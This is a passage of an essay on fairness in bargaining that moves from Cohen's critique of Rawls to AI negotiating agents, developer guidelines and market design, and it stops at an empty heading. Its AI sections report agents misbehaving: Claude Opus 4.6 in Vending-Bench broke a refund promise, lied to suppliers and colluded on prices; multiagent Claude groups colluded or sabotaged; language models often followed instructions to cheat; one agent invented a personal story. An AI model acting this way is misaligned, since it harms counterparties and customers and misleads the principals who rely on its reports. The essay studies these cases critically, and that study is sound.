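Cohen's main concern was pay. Suppose an engineer would be willing to do a demanding job for $80,000 but holds out for $200,000. The government can't simply tax away the difference, because she would then take an easier job, and the poorest people would lose the benefit of her work. It also has no way of finding out her real minimum. Applied to her, Cohen's argument runs as follows:

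1. An inequality is just only if it is necessary to make the worst-off better off.
2. The engineer's extra $120,000 is necessary only because she refuses to do the job for less. She is perfectly able to.
3. In a just society as Rawls describes it, citizens accept the difference principle themselves. They don't merely obey laws that officials have designed to fit it.
4. Someone who accepts the principle cannot treat her own refusal as a fixed fact that makes the inequality necessary.
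5. So a society with the best possible laws can still be unjust because of what people choose to do under them.

Cohen concluded that a just society also needs an *ethos*, a shared set of attitudes that guides everyday choices. He still allowed people to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent.

Rawls's defenders can reply that the difference principle applies only to the basic structure, so the engineer satisfies it by obeying the law and paying her taxes. Cohen argued that this reply fails whether or not the basic structure includes customs. Rawls focused on the basic structure because its effects are "so profound and present from the start", but customs can affect people just as deeply. If families expect daughters and not sons to do the housework, women grow up with fewer chances even though the law treats everyone alike. Rawls's reason therefore does not justify limiting the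 basic structure to coercive law. But if the basic structure includes customs, it also includes people's choices, because customs consist of what people regularly choose to do.

The dilemma works better against widespread habits than against single acts, since one engineer's salary demand or one car sale has no profound effect on anyone's life prospects. Cohen has a further argument that doesn't depend on the size of the effects. Rawls said that his just society would realise ideals such as fraternity, but citizens who always hold out for as much as they can get seem to show little fraternity.

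Cohen's ethos would require different things of the car buyer depending on who is poorer. If he is a prosperous dealer and the seller lives on a small pension, he should tell her. If he is an unemployed mechanic and she is wealthy, the difference principle gives him little reason to speak and perhaps some reason not to. A commitment to equality therefore does not always require candour.

Cohen's earlier essay "Incentives, Inequality, and Community" (1992) offers a test that doesn't depend on wealth. He asked whether people could justify their conduct face to face to those it affects. A kidnapper can truthfully tell parents that paying is the only way to get their child back, but this doesn't justify his demand, because he makes it true. The car buyer can't even tell the seller why he expects to pay only $13,000, because she would then refuse to sell. But the test may condemn too much, since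 ordinary buyers also can't reveal the most they would pay without losing their bargains, and few people think they must reveal it. A defender of the test would have to explain why the seller is entitled to the truth about her own car but not to the buyer's limit.

### Replies to Cohen

In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (2006), Scheffler denies that Rawls's focus on institutions leads to feeble redistribution or unrestrained selfishness. In a 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé, he describes the division of moral labour as a way to accommodate diverse values. For example, a parent can put her own children first at home while supporting schools that give every child a fair chance. This clears Rawls of defending greed, so the buyer can't cite him as an excuse for it, but it doesn't settle how much the buyer may keep.

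*Institutions and Social Justice* defends a clearer limit on what individuals owe. It argues that they must for the most part comply with and support just institutions, but are not responsible for reducing inequality themselves. A buyer who took this view could, without contradicting himself, keep the $4,500 and vote for a law that would have stopped him. To Cohen, this would look like accepting a principle only when someone else has to apply it.

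In 1998 Andrew Williams raised a different difficulty, that an ethos is much harder to check than the public rules institutions work through. People can find out what public rules require and whether others are following them. But they can't easily tell whether the engineer is greedy or hates the job so much that $200,000 barely makes up for it. Supporters of an ethos can answer that some injustices are impossible to detect. An employer who secretly prefers white applicants treats the others unjustly even if nobody can ever prove it.

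The car buyer's case is easier than the engineer's in one respect, because it is clear what the buyer would have to do. But others would still find it hard to show that he had recognised the car.

Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *Equality and Division*, questions whether equality is valuable in itself. If it isn't, Cohen's argument loses much of its motivation, but the car seller still has a complaint. She can object that the buyer saw her mistake and took advantage of it, even if she doesn't care whether he ends up richer than she does.

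### Murphy's case against separate principles

Philosophers call Rawls's position *dualism*. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines it as the view that institutional design and personal conduct require fundamentally different kinds of principle. Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, defends the opposing view, *monism*, which holds that the fundamental principles for judging institutions also apply to personal conduct.

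Murphy would leave much of the work to institutions, because they can often help people more reliably and spread the burden more widely. But he sees this as a practical arrangement that should change when it stops working. Suppose someone in a rich country has money to spare for relieving poverty abroad. If lobbying for better foreign aid would achieve little and a direct donation would help a great deal, it would be strange if justice required her to lobby. Rawlsians point out that individuals already have a duty to help bring about just institutions where these are missing. Murphy objects that this duty can lead people to pursue reforms with little chance of success when they could help more directly.

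For a monist, whether the law or the buyer should protect the car seller depends on which would work better. A court would have trouble establishing what the buyer noticed, while he could correct her mistake at once, so the duty seems to fall on him. But if helping the worst-off were all that mattered, it might be better for him to keep quiet and give the $4,500 to people far poorer than she is. A monist who thinks this would still wrong her needs another principle, about honesty or about what people are owed for their property, and must accept that it applies to lawmakers too.

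### Heath's middle position

Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, collected his essays on business ethics in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He starts from the purpose of competition. According to a standard theorem in economics, under certain conditions trade between self-interested people leads to an efficient result, one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. For example, buyers and sellers must know what they are trading, no trader may be powerful enough to set the price, and costs such as pollution must not fall on outsiders. When one of these conditions fails, economists call it a *market failure*.

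Heath thinks society tolerates the pursuit of profit because competition pushes firms towards efficient results. A firm that profits from a market failure, rather than from a better or cheaper product, does not serve this purpose, even if it acts legally. Lawmakers cannot deal with every market failure because laws are blunt and costly to enforce, so Heath asks firms to restrain themselves. They should compete on price and quality, reduce their customers' ignorance rather than exploit it, and not lobby against rules that correct market failures.

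A dealer who followed Heath would tell the seller that her car is the rare version. He could then bargain as hard as he liked, even down to $17,000, without considering how much she needs the money. He would be rule-bound, with more limits than honesty and legality, whereas Cohen's ethos would make him more like a fair-minded agent.

Heath's case for speaking up is weaker than it first appears because it is based on efficiency, and the buyer's silence didn't reduce the total gain, which was $1,000 either way. Any waste has to come from how people respond to such sales. If sellers expect buyers to exploit their mistakes, some will pay for valuations they would not otherwise need, and others won't sell at all.

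A duty to speak can also cause waste. A dealer who spends his weekends searching advertisements may find rare cars that would otherwise be scrapped. He will stop searching if he has to give away everything he learns. But if each find costs him $300 in time, he needs to keep only a little more than that, not $4,500. He could tell the seller that he has noticed something valuable about her car and ask for a finder's fee before saying what it is. A buyer who happened to recognise the car on the way to work has no search costs to recover.

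Another objection, from economics, is that the theorem guarantees efficiency only when all its conditions hold. If several fail, fixing one can make matters worse. A polluting monopoly keeps its output low to raise its prices, so breaking it up may lead to more pollution. A firm that keeps to Heath's limits therefore can't be sure that it is making its market more efficient, and it may be giving up money that its competitors will take. The dealer who speaks up gives up $4,500 on this car, and the next person who misreads a car's value may sell it to someone who keeps quiet.

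## Fairness built into the agent

A dealer who recognises a rare car has to decide on the spot whether to give up $4,500 to be fair, but the provider of an AI agent can make such decisions in advance for every deal the agent will handle. The provider needs a more exact instruction than "be fair", because agents that all give some weight to the other side's interests can still pay very different prices.

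### A weight, a penalty or a limit

Take the ordinary used car again, with a seller who would accept $12,000 and a buyer who would pay $15,000. This time the agent works for the buyer. Suppose for now that it knows both figures and that the seller will take any price of at least $12,000.

In one design, the buyer's agent gives the seller's gain a weight *w*. As with the seller's agent earlier, a weight below 1 doesn't change the price when the agent knows the other side's limit. With *w* = 0.5, each dollar off the price is a net gain of 0.5, so the buyer's agent takes the whole $3,000 surplus. At 1 it has no preference about the price, and above 1 it gives the whole surplus to the seller, so no weight makes it prefer a price in the middle.

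A weight matters more when something costs one side more than it benefits the other. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a price and still have to choose between pickup on Thursday and Saturday. Waiting until Saturday would save the buyer $50 and cost the seller $200. A loyal agent for the buyer holds out for Saturday unless the seller offers to pay for the earlier day. An agent with *w* = 0.5 counts the seller's $200 as $100, which is more than the buyer's $50, and agrees to Thursday. It still won't share the surplus, but it avoids doing the seller a large harm for a small benefit.

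To share the surplus, an agent needs a dislike of unequal outcomes. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted to explain why people in experiments turn down insultingly low offers and sometimes share money they could keep. If one party gains *x* and the other gains *y*, the first party's satisfaction is

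*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α is the penalty for each dollar by which the party is behind, and β is the penalty for each dollar by which it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose the provider sets β at 0.6 for the buyer's agent. At any price below $13,500 the buyer is ahead. Another dollar off the price adds $1 to the buyer's gain but widens the gap by $2, because the seller loses $1. The agent's satisfaction changes by 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so it stops at $13,500. With β at 0.4 the change is +0.2, and the agent takes the whole surplus. The behaviour flips at 0.5, so a provider can't make the agent slightly less generous by lowering β slightly. Fehr and Schmidt's rough estimates put about 40% of people at 0.6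 and the rest at 0.25 or 0. In their model, then, most people would also take the whole surplus from someone who couldn't refuse.

The remaining design is the rule-bound agent, which follows fixed limits such as honesty. In this example it also pays $12,000, because it can get that price without lying.

### A false minimum

Real agents don't know both figures. Suppose the seller's agent falsely claims that its client won't go below $14,000, and a buyer's agent with β = 0.6 believes it. The buyer's agent thinks the surplus is $1,000 and offers $14,500, so that each side appears to gain $500. In fact the seller gains $2,500.

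| Buyer's agent | Price if it knows the true minimum | Price if it believes the false one |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Weight of 0.5 on the seller's gain | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Penalty of 0.6 for being ahead | $13,500 | $14,500 |
| Loyal within fixed limits | $12,000 | $14,000 |

The lie works on all four agents, and it moves the loyal agent's price further. But once a loyal agent doubts the claim, it has a reason to offer $12,500 and see whether the seller walks away, because it gains from every dollar it can get below the claimed minimum. An agent that wants an even split has no reason to push below what it believes is the midpoint, and the seller's agent controls that belief through the minimum it claims. If the claimed minimum is *m*, the price is (*m* + 15,000)/2, so each dollar of exaggeration earns the seller 50 cents. The seller's only risk is claiming more than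 $15,000 and ending the talks.

The provider could tell the agent to distrust such claims, for instance by subtracting $1,000 from every minimum it hears. Sellers would soon learn to add $1,000, and honest sellers who didn't would get less than half the surplus. The agent could instead rely on public information, such as the $12,800 that similar cars sell for. The seller's claims can't change that figure, but it doesn't show how much this seller and this buyer would gain from a sale. An agent that refused to pay more than $12,800 would also lose the car if the seller's true minimum were $14,000, even though both sides would have gained from a sale.

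An agent needs much less information to be honest than to be fair. To avoid lying, it has to know only what it believes, but to divide a surplus fairly, it has to know what the deal is worth to a stranger who has a reason to mislead it. Honest sellers' agents would also save money for buyers who use fair-minded agents, because those agents would no longer be given a false minimum of $14,000. But an honest agent may still decline to state its client's minimum, and the buyer's agent would then have to guess.

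### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from those whose interests Claude should merely give some weight. A counterparty belongs to the second group, whether it is a person or another AI agent, which may be a copy of Claude.

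In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but without "representing their interests". Claude should be courteous to the other side's agent as long as that agent is courteous too. Claude need not follow that agent's instructions, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be hostile.

Honesty is the firmest requirement. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This standard is higher than most people's because it also rules out white lies, such as praising an unwanted gift. Claude may still withhold information. If it were selling the used car, it could refuse to reveal the $12,000 minimum but could not claim that the minimum was $14,000.

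One of their reasons for this strictness applies especially to trade. Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. A private seller who bluffs about her lowest price risks one sale, but if a widely used model were known to bluff, buyers would have to trust it less whichever seller it represented, even a truthful one.

The requirement to be considerate is harder to interpret. An agent with a modest weight on the counterparty's gain and a firm rule against lying would behave much as Anthropic's passage on negotiation describes. It would agree to the Thursday pickup but bargain for the whole surplus. The misread car is a more difficult case. If Claude acted for the buyer and recognised the rare version, it could stay silent without lying, and telling the seller would come close to representing her interests. But letting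 her lose $4,000 through a mistake that one sentence could correct hardly seems considerate. An agent that gave her gain a weight below 1 would still stay silent, because silence only moves money from her to the buyer.

Anthropic also limits how far Claude may go easy on a counterparty without its principal's knowledge. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to decline part of a task, but not to do a task badly while implying that this is the best it can do. By that standard, a Claude agent that stopped at $13,500 out of sympathy for the buyer would have to tell its principal, the seller, that it had held back.

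Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, since rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They think rules make more sense when errors are very costly, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Bargaining fits the last description well, because an agent that considers each hard-luck story on its merits gives people a reason to invent them.

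OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announces a version dated October 29, 2026, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms.

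A deal also affects the counterparty, so an agent buying a car should care about the seller too. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and a buyer who tells an agent to get the lowest price has made his intent clear. Professional norms may settle some cases. An agent that followed the norms of human brokers would bargain hard for its client without committing fraud.

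OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A ChatGPT agent would violate this if it sent car sellers to a dealer in return for a kickback, but not if it won the whole surplus from the dealer for the seller.

Neither company claims that its models reliably follow its document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

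### A shopkeeper that wanted to be nice

An agent can treat the other side too well. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them things, especially tungsten cubes, well below cost.

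For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a display of what it had paid for each item, and a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

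Anthropic suspects that much of the trouble came from training the models to be helpful. In its view, they ran the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This was generous, but it's doubtful that it was fair. Claudius's concessions rewarded the people who pressed it hardest, while a customer who paid the listed price without arguing got no concession. Claudius was also giving away the business's money, not its own.

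Wanting to be nice also didn't stop Claudius from proposing a bad deal to someone who hadn't asked for a favour. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A rule against breaking the law helps only if the agent knows the law. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for onions to be bought months later, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

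Anthropic's most helpful change was a procedure that told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Customers lost some bargains, but the shop was more likely to keep its promises to them. More explicit instructions also reduced the unwise discounts, although employees who set out to trick Claudius still managed to.

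### Considerate agents and unequal prices

Project Vend had an agent on only one side, but in December 2025 Anthropic ran a market with agents on both sides, described in *Project Deal* (2026). The 69 employees who took part each got $100 to spend and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting them again. Afterwards the employees exchanged the real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

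Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus runs determined who actually got what, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real and which model had represented them only after completing a survey.

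The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku both when selling and when buying. Across 782 sales, an Opus seller received $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In the mixed runs, participants also completed about two more deals each when Opus was their agent. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku handled the sale and $65 when Opus did.

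The gap appeared even though all of these agents were versions of Claude and Anthropic had not tried to make the market especially competitive. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. The items differed between the two groups, which may explain part of the difference, but comparisons of identical items show a gap in the same direction. An agent can be polite and truthful and still take more from a weaker negotiator. To prevent that, it would need something like Fehr and Schmidt's β, and it would have to notice that the other agent was bargaining badly.

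The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. A fair price depends partly on what the other side would have accepted, which participants never learned. Customers therefore can't be relied on to complain about an agent that bargains badly for them, or to reward one that treats others well.

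Some participants had asked their agents to be tough and others to be friendly. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the participants who wanted an aggressive agent. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After accounting for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

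These results are less reliable than those about the two models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and people who want a tough agent may differ in other ways. With only 69 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a provider's choice of model can matter more to the counterparty than what the principal tells the agent.

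One negotiation also shows how agents can meet in the middle without knowing each other's true limits. A participant named Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In its first message about buying a bike, the agent said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for only $75, Rowan's agent pleaded poverty and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Neither agent pressed its advantage, even though the buyer's agent had revealed its budget. But they split the difference between their opening offers, not between their reservation prices. This habit favours whoever opens with the more extreme figure. If the seller's agent had opened at $95, the same habit would have led to a price of $75.

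The cowboy's hardship was a joke among colleagues. A stranger's agent could tell a similar story in earnest, and an agent that made allowances for need would have trouble checking it. Some of the agents made things up even without a reason to deceive. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it had started imitating a person writing online. This happened the month before the company published its constitution, but a rule against deliberate lies may not prevent some falsehoods, because an agent can say something untrue without intending to mislead.

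### When the principal wants to cheat

Agents also have to behave well towards counterparties when their principals would prefer otherwise. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a task in which participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

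About 95% of people were honest when they did their own reporting. When people delegated it by writing explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two, most were still honest, but fewer than 95%. Another group delegated by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them benefit from lies without spelling one out. Just 12% to 16% of them were honest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. When the instructions were to cheat fully, only 25% to 40% of the human agents complied, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied well over half the time. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

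The models were older than those now in use, and the money came from a research budget rather than from another person in a negotiation. But people instruct a shopping agent in much the same way as they set the dial. "Get me the best price you can" sets a goal and leaves the methods open. Few sellers would tell an agent to invent a rival bidder, but many might be content not to ask how it got an extra $500. A limit on lying therefore has to apply even when nobody has told the agent to lie, which is also when the principal is least likely to notice a lie.

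In later tests, agents given this kind of instruction mistreated customers and suppliers. In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending business for a year. In February 2026 the company reported on Claude Opus 4.6, which it had told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a small refund and then decided not to pay it. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and it arranged with competing machines to keep prices up. No real customer lost money, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in a real shop. Even so, this was a change from about a year earlier, when much less capable Claude models with different instructions were giving away tungsten cubes.

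The agreement on prices raises a further problem for fairness dispositions. An agent that holds back from undercutting a competing agent is being considerate to it, but customers pay higher prices as a result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents sometimes colluded or engaged in sabotage, and it warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent could add up to serious failures across many. An agent disposed to treat other agents well needs to distinguish trading partners from competitors, since kindness to a competitor may harm everyone who buys from either of them.

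### Who would choose a fair agent

Providers can build a fair-minded agent only if someone will use it. The theory of *strategic delegation* examines when people gain by sending an agent whose aims differ from their own. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) makes the basic point that a negotiator can gain by handing the talks to someone who will not or cannot give way, provided the other side knows this.

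Suppose the car seller's agent can make one final offer and knows that the buyer's limit is $15,000. It asks for $14,990. A loyal buyer's agent accepts, because a gain of $10 is better than nothing. Now suppose the buyer's agent has a penalty of α = 1 for being behind. If the buyer gains *x*, the seller gains 3,000 − *x*, and the agent's satisfaction is *x* − (3,000 − 2*x*), or 3*x* − 3,000. This is negative when *x* is below $1,000, so the agent will refuse any price above $14,000. A seller's agent that knows this will ask for $14,000. The buyer ends up $990 better off because their agent would rather lose the car than accept a very unequal deal.

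A self-interested buyer would therefore want an agent that is penalized for being behind but not for being ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, he would choose a high α and set β to zero, which would remove the penalty that made the agent stop at $13,500 when it could have paid $12,000.

This kind of selfishness could still lead to prices that split the surplus fairly equally. If both sides choose agents with α = 4, each agent refuses any gain below 4 × 3,000/9, or about $1,333, so the price has to fall between $13,333 and $13,667. But either principal would do better with an agent that insisted on $2,000, and if both chose one there would be no sale. The agents also have to know how large the surplus is. An agent that overestimates it may reject a good deal because it wrongly believes its principal is getting less than the other side.

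Delegation can also make an agent gentler toward competitors. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners who choose their managers' pay before the firms compete. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner rewards sales as well as profit to make the manager more aggressive, and both firms end up earning less. When they compete on price, owners prefer managers who are less eager for sales, because competitors respond by raising their own prices. This benefits the owners at their customers' expense.

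All of these effects depend on the other side knowing what kind of agent it faces. A seller could use a model known for fair dealing and privately tell it to be ruthless. If a model's training affects its bargaining more than its instructions do, as Project Deal tentatively suggests, the choice of model would be a more believable signal than any promise. A buyer who trusted the signal might contact that seller first and spend less time haggling, which could make up for some of the money the seller gives away.

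People sometimes ask for an agent that goes easy on the other side. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that he was dealing with coworkers and wanted them to think of him as nice, "not a haggler". He would see them again the next day. Someone selling a car to a stranger has less reason to accept a lower price in order to seem nice.

The best-known evidence on whether people would buy products that follow the ethics they praise comes from surveys about self-driving cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, questioned nearly 2,000 Americans in six studies. In one of them, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers no matter who else was harmed, though they liked the idea of other people owning cars that would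 sacrifice passengers to save more lives.

People surveyed were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice its passengers when that would save more lives. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one was 21 under such a law and 59 without regulation. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that the law could lead to more deaths if it put people off a safer technology.

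These answers were about imaginary cars, and few people will fear an even split as much as they fear death. Most people also both buy and sell over a lifetime, so they may get back through one fair agent what they lose through another. But a dealer who sells hundreds of cars a year to people who know less than he does would give up money on most deals and rarely get any back, so he has the strongest reason to look for a tougher agent.

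A provider might get around this reluctance by not telling customers that its agent goes easy on the other side. Participants in Project Deal, after all, mostly didn't notice when a weak agent cost them a few dollars. But hiding this would conflict with the duty of loyalty that American law imposes on human agents, and with Anthropic's rule that Claude must not hide a half-hearted effort. Once the provider tells its customers, they can choose another agent.

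## Fairness secured by the design of the market

Customers can't get around a marketplace's rules by switching to a tougher agent. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that looks for good rules. Designers assume that traders pursue their own ends. They decide what each trader may report and how the reports determine who trades and at what price, aiming to make self-interest lead to the result they want. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if every trader does best by reporting the truth. The strong version requires this to hold whatever the others report, while a weaker version requires it only on average, when the others are honest too.

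### Honesty without scruples

The economist William Vickrey described the classic example in 1961. Suppose three buyers submit sealed bids for the used car, and the most they would pay is $15,000, $14,000 and $13,000. The highest bidder gets the car but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their limits, the first buyer pays $14,000. Bidding $14,500 wouldn't lower that price, because it depends only on the other bids, and bidding less than $14,000 would lose the car. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that bidding below the limit can only make a buyer miss a profitable purchase, while bidding above it can only add an unprofitable one. A purely loyal agent would therefore bid its client's true limit even without any training in honesty.

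The rule does not stop the seller's agent from entering a fake bid of $14,900 and collecting another $900, so the marketplace still has to check that bids are real. The rule also does not guarantee an even split. If the other two buyers were each willing to pay only $12,100, the winner would pay that amount and take nearly the whole surplus.

### Random traders

Many exchanges use a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, everyone can see the best of each, and a sale happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. In the late 1980s, students in a Carnegie Mellon University course wrote programs to trade in one and wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, Shyam Sunder. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code. Its sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and its buyers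 bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to them.

The trading programs in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) bid at random, had no memory, learned nothing and didn't try to maximise anything. Yet a market of six such buyers and six such sellers captured about 99% of the available surplus, roughly as much as human traders did. The paper concludes that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. Even when bids are random, buyers who value the good more tend to bid more, and the rules give priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask.

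If market rules can make up for traders' lack of intelligence, as Gode and Sunder argued, they may also make up for a lack of kindness. But Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the rules contributed less than Gode and Sunder thought. The random traders never made an offer that would lose them money, and traders without this restriction did much worse. Gode and Sunder treated the restriction as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that it is part of the traders' behavior, since no marketplace could enforce it without information about what a good is worth to each buyer, which marketplaces don't have.

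Prices also never settled down. The standard deviation of prices in a typical period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders. Two buyers who arrived minutes apart could pay very different amounts for the same thing. A measure of efficiency does not capture this because it depends only on whether the right people traded.

AI agents don't bid at random, and some do worse than random bidders as a result. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put 11 buying agents and 11 selling agents in a double auction, told each one only its own reservation price and instructed it to maximise profit. Six sales at around $2 would have realised the whole surplus. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents realised 36% to 67% of it, depending on the round, and markets of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents realised 58% to 83%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, at 79% to 91%.

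Most of the agents improved on the standing offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually refused to close a deal until the gap between bid and ask had almost vanished, and many rounds reached their limit of 300 turns first. A longer limit might have allowed more sales, and the figures aren't directly comparable with Gode and Sunder's, because the traders had different costs and values. Still, a procedure that works well for people worked badly for agents that each held out for the last cent.

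Brewer and Ratan (2017), in *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, found something similar with much simpler programs. They mixed random traders with "snipers", which seek higher profits. With few snipers, both efficiency and the division of profits matched economic theory. Once the number of snipers passed a threshold, efficiency fell and profits became more unequal than theory predicts. Aldridge adds that the case for relying on market structure depends on traders making independent mistakes, whereas thousands of agents running on the same model may all make the same one.

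### When competition overrides kindness

Competition can also make an agent's concern for fairness irrelevant. Suppose two sellers have identical cars, each would accept $12,000, and one buyer would pay up to $15,000. Suppose also that everyone dislikes unequal outcomes in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe, with each person's penalties averaged over the other two. The seller who misses the sale gains nothing, while the buyer and the other seller gain $3,000 between them whatever the price, so the loser's penalty for being behind is always the same. A seller therefore can't reduce that penalty by letting a rival sell at a "fair" price. Each seller prefers making the sale at any price above $12,000 to losing it, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $12,000.

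The buyer's agent doesn't stop them, even with the penalty of 0.6 that made it pay $13,500 when there was only one seller. Another dollar off the price now widens its lead over the winning seller by $2 and over the losing seller by $1, an average of $1.50. With the 0.6 penalty, that lowers the agent's satisfaction by 90 cents, so it still gains 10 cents from each dollar it saves.

People in experiments behave much like this. *14.127 Behavioral Economics. Lecture 11* (Gabaix, 2004) summarises the typical results. When one person proposes how to divide a dollar and another can reject the proposal, the usual offer is about 30 cents. When several proposers compete for one responder, the winning offer is the whole dollar. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, they get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt argue that the same mix of fair and selfish people can produce all three results,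 depending on the situation.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, identify a more general condition for markets in which nobody can influence prices. If people's ranking of goods for themselves doesn't depend on what anyone else has, those who care about others buy exactly what selfish people would. Someone who adds half of everybody else's welfare to their own meets this condition. They may want others to do well, but they can't help them by buying different goods, because their purchases don't change prices.

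In such a market, nobody can tell from an agent's purchases whether it is fair-minded. A provider that tests its agent only in busy markets will therefore learn little about how it would treat a lone seller with no other offers. *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (Heidhues and Riedel, 2007) points to exceptions. Concern for others typically changes behaviour when outcomes are uncertain, and it affects demand for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay.

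The usual case for leaving market outcomes alone is also weaker when traders care about each other. The theorem behind Heath's defence of competition assumes that traders are self-interested. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the theorem generally fails when people care about others, because everyone, including the rich, might prefer some redistribution of income that no single purchase can bring about.

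### The whole surplus for one side

Competition can leave one side with nothing even when every worthwhile sale takes place. Suppose five buyers would each pay $15,000 for a car, and four sellers would each accept $12,000. The buyer who is about to miss out will raise the bid, so the price climbs to $15,000 and the sellers take all $12,000 of surplus. If two more sellers arrive, there are six cars for five buyers, so the price falls to $12,000 and the buyers take all the surplus. Both markets are perfectly efficient, and the traders are no greedier or kinder in one than in the other.

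This happens in laboratories too. Brewer and Ratan cite experiments from 1965 and 1990 in which theory predicted that one side would get all the profit, and prices among human traders slowly moved to that extreme. A designer who wants a more even division has to aim for it separately, for example with a rule that sets the price halfway between bid and ask.

### One buyer, one seller and two secrets

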